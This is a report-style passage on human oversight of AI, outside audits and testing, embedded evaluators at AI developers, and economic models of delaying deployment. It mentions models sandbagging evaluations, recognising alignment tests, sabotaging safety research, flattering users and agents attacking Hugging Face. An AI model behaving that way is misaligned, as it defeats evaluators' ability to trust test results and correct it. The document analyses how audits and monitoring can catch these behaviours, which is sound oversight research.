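Green's second objection is that an ineffective overseer can make matters worse, because the overseer reassures the public and takes the blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the investigators, since they had chosen to use the system.

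Green proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and wait for public review and approval. Most of his evidence concerns older predictive tools, so it may not apply to language models. It also doesn't show that the algorithms would do less harm without human oversight, and he does not recommend removing it.

### When a person and an AI do better together

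*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation. A g of 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium.

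| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating text, images or other content | +0.19 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

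People usually did better with AI than without it, but a person and an AI working together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. These pairs did better at creating content than at making decisions, although the gain of 0.19 could be due to chance because few experiments tested content creation.

In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy and an AI with 73 percent. When people saw the AI's answer and made the final decision, accuracy was 69 percent, so they must have overruled the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. In a bird identification experiment by the same researchers, people alone were 81 percent accurate, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, oversight by the same people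 will become less useful as AI systems overtake them.

These experiments measured accuracy and quality rather than harm. A reviewer who makes ten recommendations worse without causing harm, but prevents one wrongful eviction, lowers the average score and may still be worth employing.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities began using a model that estimated the risk that an application for childcare benefits was inaccurate. If an application got a high score, the authorities suspended payments and a civil servant reviewed the application. The process included the human check that many laws require. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes what the reviewers could do.

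Reviewers could ask parents for more evidence and label a parent a fraudster for even a small error, but they could not see what information had produced a score. The model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and reviewers could not tell whether nationality had raised a high score. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

Other parts of the process left no room for judgement. The authorities could reclaim everything a family had received because of one missing signature. If a parent who had been labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authorities automatically recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence, and the parent could no longer repay in instalments. The authorities also had to recover enough money to pay for their fraud detection, which gave them a reason to pursue weak cases.

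By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims, and the affair had brought down the government. More reviewers working under the same rules would probably have processed more accusations. Showing them the reasons for each score might have revealed that the model used nationality, but it would not have made the repayment rules less harsh. As Amnesty International acknowledges, the model was only one part of the scandal.

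### How much a team of reviewers can catch

Even a good reviewer can check only a limited number of cases. Suppose an agency's system makes a million decisions a day and 1 percent of them, or 10,000, are wrong. The agency has 200 reviewers who work eight hours a day and spend two minutes on each case. Each reviews 240 cases, so the team reviews 48,000. If the agency picks those cases at random, about 480 of them will be wrong. Reviewers who catch 70 percent of errors will find 336, and the other 9,664 errors will go through.

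Hiring another 200 people would raise the number of errors found each day to 672. Checking every decision would take nearly 4,200 people, who would still miss 3,000 errors a day.

Reviewers can also make things worse. If they overturn 2 percent of the correct decisions they see, they will create about 950 errors a day while correcting 336.

The agency can do much better by sending reviewers the cases in which the system is least confident. The benefit depends on how many of the errors are among those cases:

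| Share of all errors among the 48,000 reviewed cases | Errors corrected | New errors created | Net reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% (random choice) | 336 | 950 | −614 |
| 25% | 1,750 | 910 | 840 |
| 50% | 3,500 | 860 | 2,640 |
| 80% | 5,600 | 800 | 4,800 |

With half of the errors in the pile, the same 200 people find more than ten times as many as before. But this works only if the system tends to be unsure when it is wrong, because reviewers never see the cases it is confident about. A benefits system that receives a false income figure may be completely confident in the wrong answer, and a swindler will try to make a fraudulent claim look ordinary.

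The agency could therefore set aside 5,000 of the 48,000 reviews for cases chosen at random. Reviewers would find only about 35 errors among them, but those errors would show what the system gets wrong when it is confident. Appeals are another way to find such errors, because the people affected often know facts that the system lacks. However, Green warns that many people do not know they can appeal or cannot afford to, and that the harm may already have happened by the time they appeal.

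Targeting also assumes that reviewers still catch 70 percent of errors when the cases are harder. They might catch more, because errors would be common enough to keep them alert, whereas a reviewer who approved everything in the random pile would be right 99 percent of the time. They might catch fewer, since cases that confuse the system may confuse people too. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well the people and the AI performed together. Using confidence to choose the cases is different, but the finding is a reason to measure the share of errors reviewers catch rather than assume it is 70 percent.

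### Using AI to help people judge AI

Many AI researchers hope to improve human oversight with more AI. A second model would point out possible mistakes in the first model's work, and a person would decide whether each criticism was right. If a model writes 2,000 lines of code, a programmer might need a day to review them all. But if the second model reports that one line lets strangers read customers' records, the programmer can check that line in minutes. The proposal depends on flaws being easier to confirm than to find.

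In one form of human oversight, two models argue for different answers and a person judges the debate. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories. The models could quote the stories, but the judges could not read them. Judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without one. The result is encouraging, but every question had a definite answer in the text, and one model always argued for it. An official deciding whether a hiring system is fair has no text that settles the question.

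More recent evidence covers many kinds of work with generative AI, though not specifically judging AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 results that also included AI working alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The 2024 finding was similar, though it came from almost entirely different studies.

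Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled a different part of the task. For oversight, this suggests letting the second model search for problems and the person judge them, instead of having both make the whole decision. The advice is tentative because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, and the three researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

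A second model might also miss the same errors as the first, especially if the two learned from similar data. In the capacity calculation, a second model could raise the share of errors that reach reviewers from 50 to 80 percent. Reviewers would still never see the remaining 20 percent if both models were confident about those cases.

### Whose agency oversight protects

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, addressed human control in *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, an Ethics Advice Mechanism statement issued jointly with the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors on 16 November 2026. The two groups argue that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice" and that governments should keep existing legislation strong. They say lower-risk uses could spread faster, while systems that are high-risk, highly autonomous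 or hard to reverse would need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards.

This is a sensible way to ration reviewers' time, because mistakes that are easy to undo need less checking beforehand. The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it, and to learn from failures and near misses. Like Green, they would not rely on the human overseer to ensure safety.

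DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary from a nonprofit institute, asks whose agency the advisers mean. It describes a hypothetical housing clerk who has 40 minutes to check a ranked list of 200 applicants, or 12 seconds each. The clerk may move any name but cannot see what the ranking left out, and the applicants have no way to explain their circumstances. The clerk formally makes the final decision, but neither the clerk nor the applicants have much influence over who gets a home. The advisers call for "meaningful human oversight", but unless regulators define the phrase, a housing office could claim that this arrangement qualifies.

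### What an overseer needs

The clerk mainly lacks time. A reviewer needs enough time to understand a case and must be able to act before the decision takes effect. A competent reviewer also knows something relevant that the system does not, as people did with the birds but not with the hotel reviews. The Dutch reviewers lacked information because they could see a score but not the reasons for it.

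Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded false debts from welfare recipients, shows why these three are not enough. It initially seems to support the view that harm comes from removing people. According to an extract published by Self-Employed Australia, the Royal Commission into Robodebt found that the scheme's designers aimed to "reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement" in the department's work. *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (InDaily Queensland, 2023) reports that the government created thousands of permanent jobs in response.

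But at least one of the remaining staff had already found the problem. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote that staff were being asked "to ignore evidence that no debt exists", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The Canberra Times reports that her warnings went unheeded and she retired in mid-2017, while the scheme continued. Taylor understood the cases and could see the evidence, but she lacked the authority to stop the debts, and more colleagues without that authority could not have stopped them either. OpenAI's expert testers were in a similar position when they sensed something was off about the flattering version of GPT-4o and the company released it anyway.

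Overseers must also be able to use this authority without being punished. If a manager judges reviewers by cases per hour, spending 20 minutes on a suspicious case will lower a reviewer's rating. An agency that funds its fraud checks with the money it recovers will not want reviewers to clear too many families.

Oversight is likely to fail if any of these conditions is missing. Most of the evidence for them comes from failures, so it is harder to say how much harm oversight prevents when all of them hold. An agency could find out by planting known errors among real cases, then recording how many its reviewers catch and whether anyone reverses the erroneous decisions. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into luggage scans. Someone outside the agency should run the test, since the agency would prefer to report that its overseers are effective.

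## What can audits and tests establish?

AI developers have a reason to prefer good news about their own systems, so regulators and customers increasingly want outside checks. Outsiders can test a model, for example by giving it thousands of requests to see whether it will help with a cyberattack. They can audit an algorithm that an organisation already uses, such as an employer's program for ranking applicants, and measure how it treats people. They can also audit a whole company, including its security, its unreleased models and how its managers decide what is safe enough.

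A company can do well in one of these examinations and badly in another. A model that refuses to help hackers may still rank women below equally qualified men, and a company whose public models behave well may guard an unreleased one poorly.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that British and American government institutes found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then addressed them. Tests that find no failures can put an upper limit on how often failures are likely to happen, but they cannot rule them out.

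### How much a clean test rules out

Suppose testers give a model n tasks and it fails none of them. The tests are independent, so the result of one does not affect the chance of failing another. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The testers want the highest failure rate that would still give a clean run 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the testers would have had less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures.

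| Clean tests | Failure rate they still allow | Failures a day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but the tests have not shown that it is. A million failures a day would be tolerable if the chatbot were getting dates wrong, but not if it were explaining how to make a pathogen.

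Testers can automatically ask a system millions of short questions. Long tasks are much harder to test in such numbers, because someone often has to judge whether an agent did the work honestly. If that takes half an hour per task, one person working full time would need about nine months to check 3,000 tasks.

The average failure rate is also a poor guide to misuse, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt to get around a model's safeguards has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Testers therefore use red-teaming, in which skilled people try to make the system fail. If they don't succeed, the developer learns what those people could not do in the time they had, which is useful but does not give a failure rate.

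### Tests that differ from real use

The 3/n bound holds only if the test tasks resemble real ones and come up in the same proportions. Suppose 1 percent of real use consists of conversations that last for hours, and the testers tried only short ones. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the model could still fail in every long conversation. The overall bound is then about 1.1 percent, or 11 million failures a day instead of 1 million. More short tests could never bring it below 1 percent.

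Tests may also be less independent than they look. Testers who write 30 questions and reword each one 100 times have 3,000 tests, but if the model treats every version of a question alike, they learn only as much as they would from 30. Even if the model passes them all, its failure rate could still be as high as about 10 percent.

Brundage and colleagues describe other ways a test can mislead. The company may change the model's instructions, filters or tools after the test, so that customers use a different system from the one the testers examined. The model may have seen the questions during training. It may also do badly on purpose to stay below a capability threshold, a behavior researchers call sandbagging. Auditors can guard against some of these problems by keeping their questions secret and hiding distinctive text among them, which lets them check later whether a model was trained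 on the test.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test as it happens is harder to guard against. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation examines what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. For example, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), also at the institute, had four earlier models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and checked whether the models would sabotage safety research.

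If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results are a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere. But a model can also consider that it might be in a test and then act as it would have anyway, so the 96 percent figure does not mean that 96 percent of the results are wrong. Good behaviour in the test can't show whether considering this changed what the model did.

A cautious tester might count only the cases in which the model did not say it might be in a test. If it said so in the same share, 96 percent, of 3,000 clean tests, only 120 would be left, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.1 to 2.5 percent. Even this bound may be too low, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is, if it breaks a rule because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

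Testers can respond by making their scenarios more realistic, studying the model's internal activity or examining records of real use. The last two depend on what the developer lets them see. Souly, Kirk and colleagues could read the full written reasoning of the three Anthropic models they tested, but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts, treats audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents as complementary. Developers need monitoring and investigations more when they can trust tests before release less.

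### New York's audits of hiring algorithms

An algorithm that does one job and leaves a record of real decisions should be much easier to audit than a frontier model. New York City has required audits of such algorithms in hiring since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion must get an independent audit for race and gender bias every year, publish the results, and tell applicants about the tool in a notice with the job listing.

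The central measurement in an audit of a hiring tool is the ratio between two groups' selection rates. If a tool selects 30 percent of the men who apply and 21 percent of the women, the ratio is 0.7. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. An auditor can calculate the ratio from ordinary records, but it does not show whether the tool picks people who are good at the job.

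For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 (4.6 percent) had posted audits and 13 (3.3 percent) had posted notices. The employers without posted audits did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used a tool it covers.

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition. An employer whose recruiters glance at every score might conclude that its tool is exempt. An applicant who finds no audit on the employer's website cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

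Employers also have a reason to hide bad results, because a rejected applicant could use them in a lawsuit. The researchers suspect that some lawyers consider it less risky to ignore the law than to publish evidence of bias. If so, the published audits make the tools look fairer as a group than they are. For example, if 40 of 100 tools are fair and only the employers using those 40 publish, someone who reads every audit will find no unfair tools.

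In December 2025 the State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller found that the city had problems handling complaints and made errors when it reviewed whether employers complied.

It would probably help if the city decided which tools the law covers and if auditors sent every result to the regulator, including the bad ones. Employers' fear of lawsuits is harder to address. Protecting them from lawsuits might persuade more of them to publish, but it would take a remedy away from the applicants the law is meant to help.

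### Auditing a whole company

Brundage and colleagues propose auditing frontier AI companies for four categories of risk. The first is intentional misuse, as when criminals use a model for fraud or cyberattacks. The second is unintended behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting important files. The third is information security, which includes the theft of a model or of users' data. The fourth is what the paper calls emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

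Brundage and colleagues compared these categories with the 300 most recent cases in the AI Incident Database. Every case that did not fit either involved no frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. But the database records separate incidents, so it would miss slow changes in society. Brundage and colleagues deliberately exclude such changes, including the loss of skills as people rely on AI. A company could therefore pass the audit while its products contributed to the decline in adaptive capacity that Battu models.

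One argument for auditing a company as a whole is that auditors can be right about one model and wrong about the company's risks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July included an unreleased research prototype, which an audit of OpenAI's public products would not have covered. A company might also connect a safe model to a new tool that lets it do damage. Or its public service might be secure while the computers that store its models are not. A thief who copied a model could then run it without the safeguards the auditors had approved.

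### Four levels of assurance

Auditors differ in how much information they can access, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels that readers can use to judge how far to trust an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Usual length | What auditors can see | What they can be fairly sure of | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | The system has no obvious dangerous ability or missing safeguard | Abilities that are hard to draw out; false statements by the company |
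| 2 (moderate) | Months or longer | Some of the inner workings of important systems; samples of training records; past incidents; staff from several departments | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own rules in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere; secret training runs; careful fraud |
| 3 (high) | Several years | Every model, training data, detailed records of computing power, and any decision | The company has no large secret training runs and is hiding few serious problems | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
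| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | The company is complying even if it wants to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At level 1, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them, while at level 2 they repeat some of its tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This is the largest practical difference between the two levels. Level 4 is meant to be strong enough to verify an agreement between rival countries such as the United States and China.

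Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI because evaluators have already shown that it is possible. One of the first examples, they say, is METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work. METR used Anthropic's unpublished internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with important employees. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 1 audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, with great uncertainty.

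Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The newest abilities are the least well understood, and if risk grows with capability, a mistaken audit of a leading company would do the most damage. Level 2 would cost $1 million or more, which is still cheap for such a company. In January 2026, they thought it would be achievable by mid-2026 if auditors and companies agreed on standard methods and on ways to protect trade secrets.

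Brundage and colleagues judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, but thought that with heavy investment level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year. To rule out a secret training run, auditors would have to account for how a company used all its computing power, which is technically difficult. They would also need software that automatically detected important changes in models and, for level 4, chips whose past use could be proved.

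These levels are predictions of what auditors would find rather than results from actual audits. Several contributors to the paper also work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work if companies followed the paper's advice. An oversight body could test the predictions by planting flaws and checking whether auditors find them, as an agency can do with its human reviewers.

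### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to please them. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. Forbidding companies to pay more for good results isn't enough, because an auditor may soften a report to win the next contract. Even a nonprofit that takes no money from a developer may worry about losing access to the developer's next model.

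Insurers, a regulator's fund or a levy on the industry could pay instead. Insurers are an attractive choice because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well they work.

Some of the best evidence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely say that a factory met the pollution standard, and that the factories then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much the source of payment mattered. Checking auditors' work would also be harder in AI, where two experts may disagree about what a test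 means.

Anthropic has chosen an auditor it already does business with. In September it announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic accepts that pooled or government funding would be better than paying Accenture directly, but neither exists yet.

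Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) sets out the company's criteria, including that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that Anthropic's fees may matter little to it. But it relies on Claude Code and helps its own clients adopt AI, so a bad report could embarrass it, which leaves its independence open to question.

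### Evaluators inside the companies

Accenture's staff will have the employee-like access that Amodei wants for embedded evaluators. They can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about it and talk to the people who make them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught incidents such as July's, which arose much earlier in development.

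Anthropic has also given METR this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

The results appeared in November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended heavily on the removed evidence. It added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's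 research, the quantity Anthropic uses in its own capability threshold.

METR has shown that it will contradict Anthropic. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the danger of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The review is better evidence of independence than a promise would be, though one critical review doesn't prove that an evaluator never holds back.

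OpenAI has been more restrictive. Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more limited than he promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the terms fall short.

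Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed from Apollo's two reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

A stricter rule applies to conversations with staff. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a safety monitor was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours but gives the company some control over the evidence most likely to reveal a gap between its written rules and its practice.

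Limited access may already be restricting what audits can establish. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the project. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. An inconclusive report would still be useful if it explained what Apollo could not examine, but it would not establish that the models are safe.

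The other evaluators have different jobs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and he relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but the public has less reason to treat it as an independent audit.

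These early agreements could influence many later ones, since six American companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers give their findings little weight. Better contracts can secure access and resources, but the weight given to findings depends on whether anyone with the power to delay a model acts on them.

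### Investigating the July attack

Outsiders need somewhat different access after an accident. Following the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would work with METR on an independent assessment of its models' behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators of such incidents to be able to:

1. run every model involved and try to reproduce what it did, which could show whether it would have gone further in other circumstances;
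2. read complete records of the incident and interview staff;
3. search the training data for similar behaviour, to find out whether training had rewarded it;
4. ideally, have models trained without parts of that data, to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested publishing basic facts sooner.

OpenAI has since offered METR, as an embedded evaluator, access to some of the same material. METR can sample saved versions of a model, records of its attempts at tasks during training and reports from the systems that monitor it. It can also set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. If a model learned a bad habit in an earlier or smaller run, METR might see the habit but be unable to trace its cause.

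Unlike a tester, an investigator doesn't need to run thousands of tests to find a failure, because it has already happened. But the developer has to notice the failure first, which took OpenAI about a week, and has to keep the evidence. If a company deletes old versions of a model or the records of what its agents did, an investigator cannot recover them later, however much access the company grants.

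## What does delay cost, and what does it buy?

A thorough audit or investigation can take months. If a developer waits for the result, people get a useful system later, but researchers may discover a danger in time or learn how to reduce it. The earlier decision table covered a single choice between deploying and delaying. Economists have also modelled how fast to go and how long to wait. Their answers differ widely because they disagree about how people learn, what people value and how well safety research works.

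### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, such as mass unemployment or a wave of cyberattacks. If it does, every industry using it suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. The damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. For example, a system that writes better reports also writes more convincing disinformation.

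At first nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but people learn by waiting, because each year without one makes it less likely that one is coming. In the main example, that chance starts at 20 percent, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, the chance has fallen to 8.4 percent.

A planner who cares about everyone would let an industry switch once

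G > μ × λ × η × S

Here G is the extra output per year from switching, and μ is the current chance that a disaster is coming. λ is the yearly rate at which a coming disaster arrives (0.05 in the example), η is the chance that the industry cannot switch back (0.5), and S is the total loss to an industry that cannot. As μ falls and G rises, more industries switch, starting with the least dangerous. In the example, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, and the formula gives these shares of industries using the new one:

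| Years without a disaster | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | New technology improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |

Full adoption takes about 40 years with the slower-improving technology and almost 60 with the faster-improving one. The faster one takes longer because its potential damage also grows faster, and because most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small share of them.

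The result holds only if the damage is larger than the benefit. If an industry would still prefer the new technology after a disaster, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt it sooner.

Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too early, because others would bear part of the damage. They might also start with the most dangerous uses, if those are the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, or barring it from the most dangerous industries until the risk of disaster is low enough.

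The weakest assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is that people learn about a technology's effects equally fast whether or not anyone uses it. A school system that followed the model's advice would keep AI out of classrooms for decades and expect to learn just as much about its effects on pupils as if it had used it. Acemoglu and Lensman made the assumption mostly for simplicity and acknowledge that early use might teach people more. They also say the values in their example are very uncertain.

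### Learning by using the technology

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that people discover harm only by using the technology. The model has two periods, and the chance of noticing a harm in the first equals the share of the economy that uses the technology.

Suppose that using AI everywhere for one period brings a benefit of 1 and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. The second period counts 90 percent as much as the first. If people could learn nothing, they should use AI only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent.

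Now suppose they can learn from using AI and withdraw it if it proves harmful. If the chance of harm is 35 percent, using AI everywhere loses 0.4 on average in the first period (1 − 0.35 × 4). But the 65 percent chance that AI proves safe makes the second period worth 0.585 on average (0.9 × 0.65). The expected net gain is 0.185, so finding out whether AI is safe justifies the expected first-period loss. The highest acceptable chance of harm rises from 25 to 39 percent.

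If they cannot withdraw AI, learning can push either way. With a 20 percent chance of harm, people who could learn nothing would use AI everywhere, but those who can learn should start with about 69 percent of the economy. With a 27 percent chance, people who could learn nothing would not use AI at all, but those who can learn should try it in about 45 percent. Gans also considers learning in a laboratory, which resembles Acemoglu and Lensman's learning by waiting. Compared with learning nothing, the effect on first-period use is as follows:

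| How people discover harm | If they can withdraw AI | If they cannot withdraw AI |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | More use | Less use by optimists, more by pessimists |
| In a laboratory | No change | Less use by optimists, no change for pessimists |

Optimists here are people who would have used AI without learning anything. Gans thinks laboratory tests work best when conditions outside the laboratory are similar to those inside it, and worst when people change their behaviour in response to AI. For instance, a school trial might show that pupils cheat on essays without showing how teachers would eventually change their assignments.

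Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman partly over a question of fact, and the answer varies from harm to harm. OpenAI discovered how badly the flattering version of GPT-4o behaved only after releasing it, and withdrew it within days, which fits Gans's model well. The model doesn't fit leaded petrol well, because wider use speeds up learning only if someone can trace the harm to its cause.

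Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, all of which have happened before. His argument for learning by use doesn't extend to a harm that would leave no later period in which to act on what was learned.

### How much extinction risk could growth justify?

The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long people should go on using an AI that makes them richer but might kill everyone. Suppose AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year, and each year of using it brings a 1 percent risk of human extinction. Jones's rule is to continue until

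v(c) = g/δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, c is consumption per person and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In this example g/δ is 10. Economists value a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption, so v(c) starts at 6 and it is worth using AI. As people get richer, additional wealth matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when v(c) reaches 10.

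How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones measures it with a number, γ:

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. A one-in-three risk of extinction is then acceptable in exchange for a 55-fold increase in consumption.

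If γ is 2, welfare has an upper limit. With today's consumption set at 1 and the welfare of the dead at 0, welfare is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. It is 6 today and approaches 7 as consumption grows. People with these preferences would reject any gamble with more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction, even if the prize were infinite wealth. Many economists use values of γ above 1, so ordinary assumptions lead to considerable caution.

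The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ falls to 5, which is below the current value of a year of life, so people should not use the AI at all under any of the three values of γ. Jones admits he made up both risk figures, so the table shows how sensitive the answer is rather than what anyone should do.

People would also disagree because their circumstances differ. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption, and would accept even the 2 percent risk for a while. In *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, a summary from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, Jones warns that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person, and so take gambles that most of the people affected would refuse.

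Jones's case for caution when γ is above 1 has one large exception. If AI also produces treatments that extend life, the added years do not lose value as quickly as extra wealth does. Jones finds that such gains could make large extinction risks acceptable even to people who would take little risk for money.

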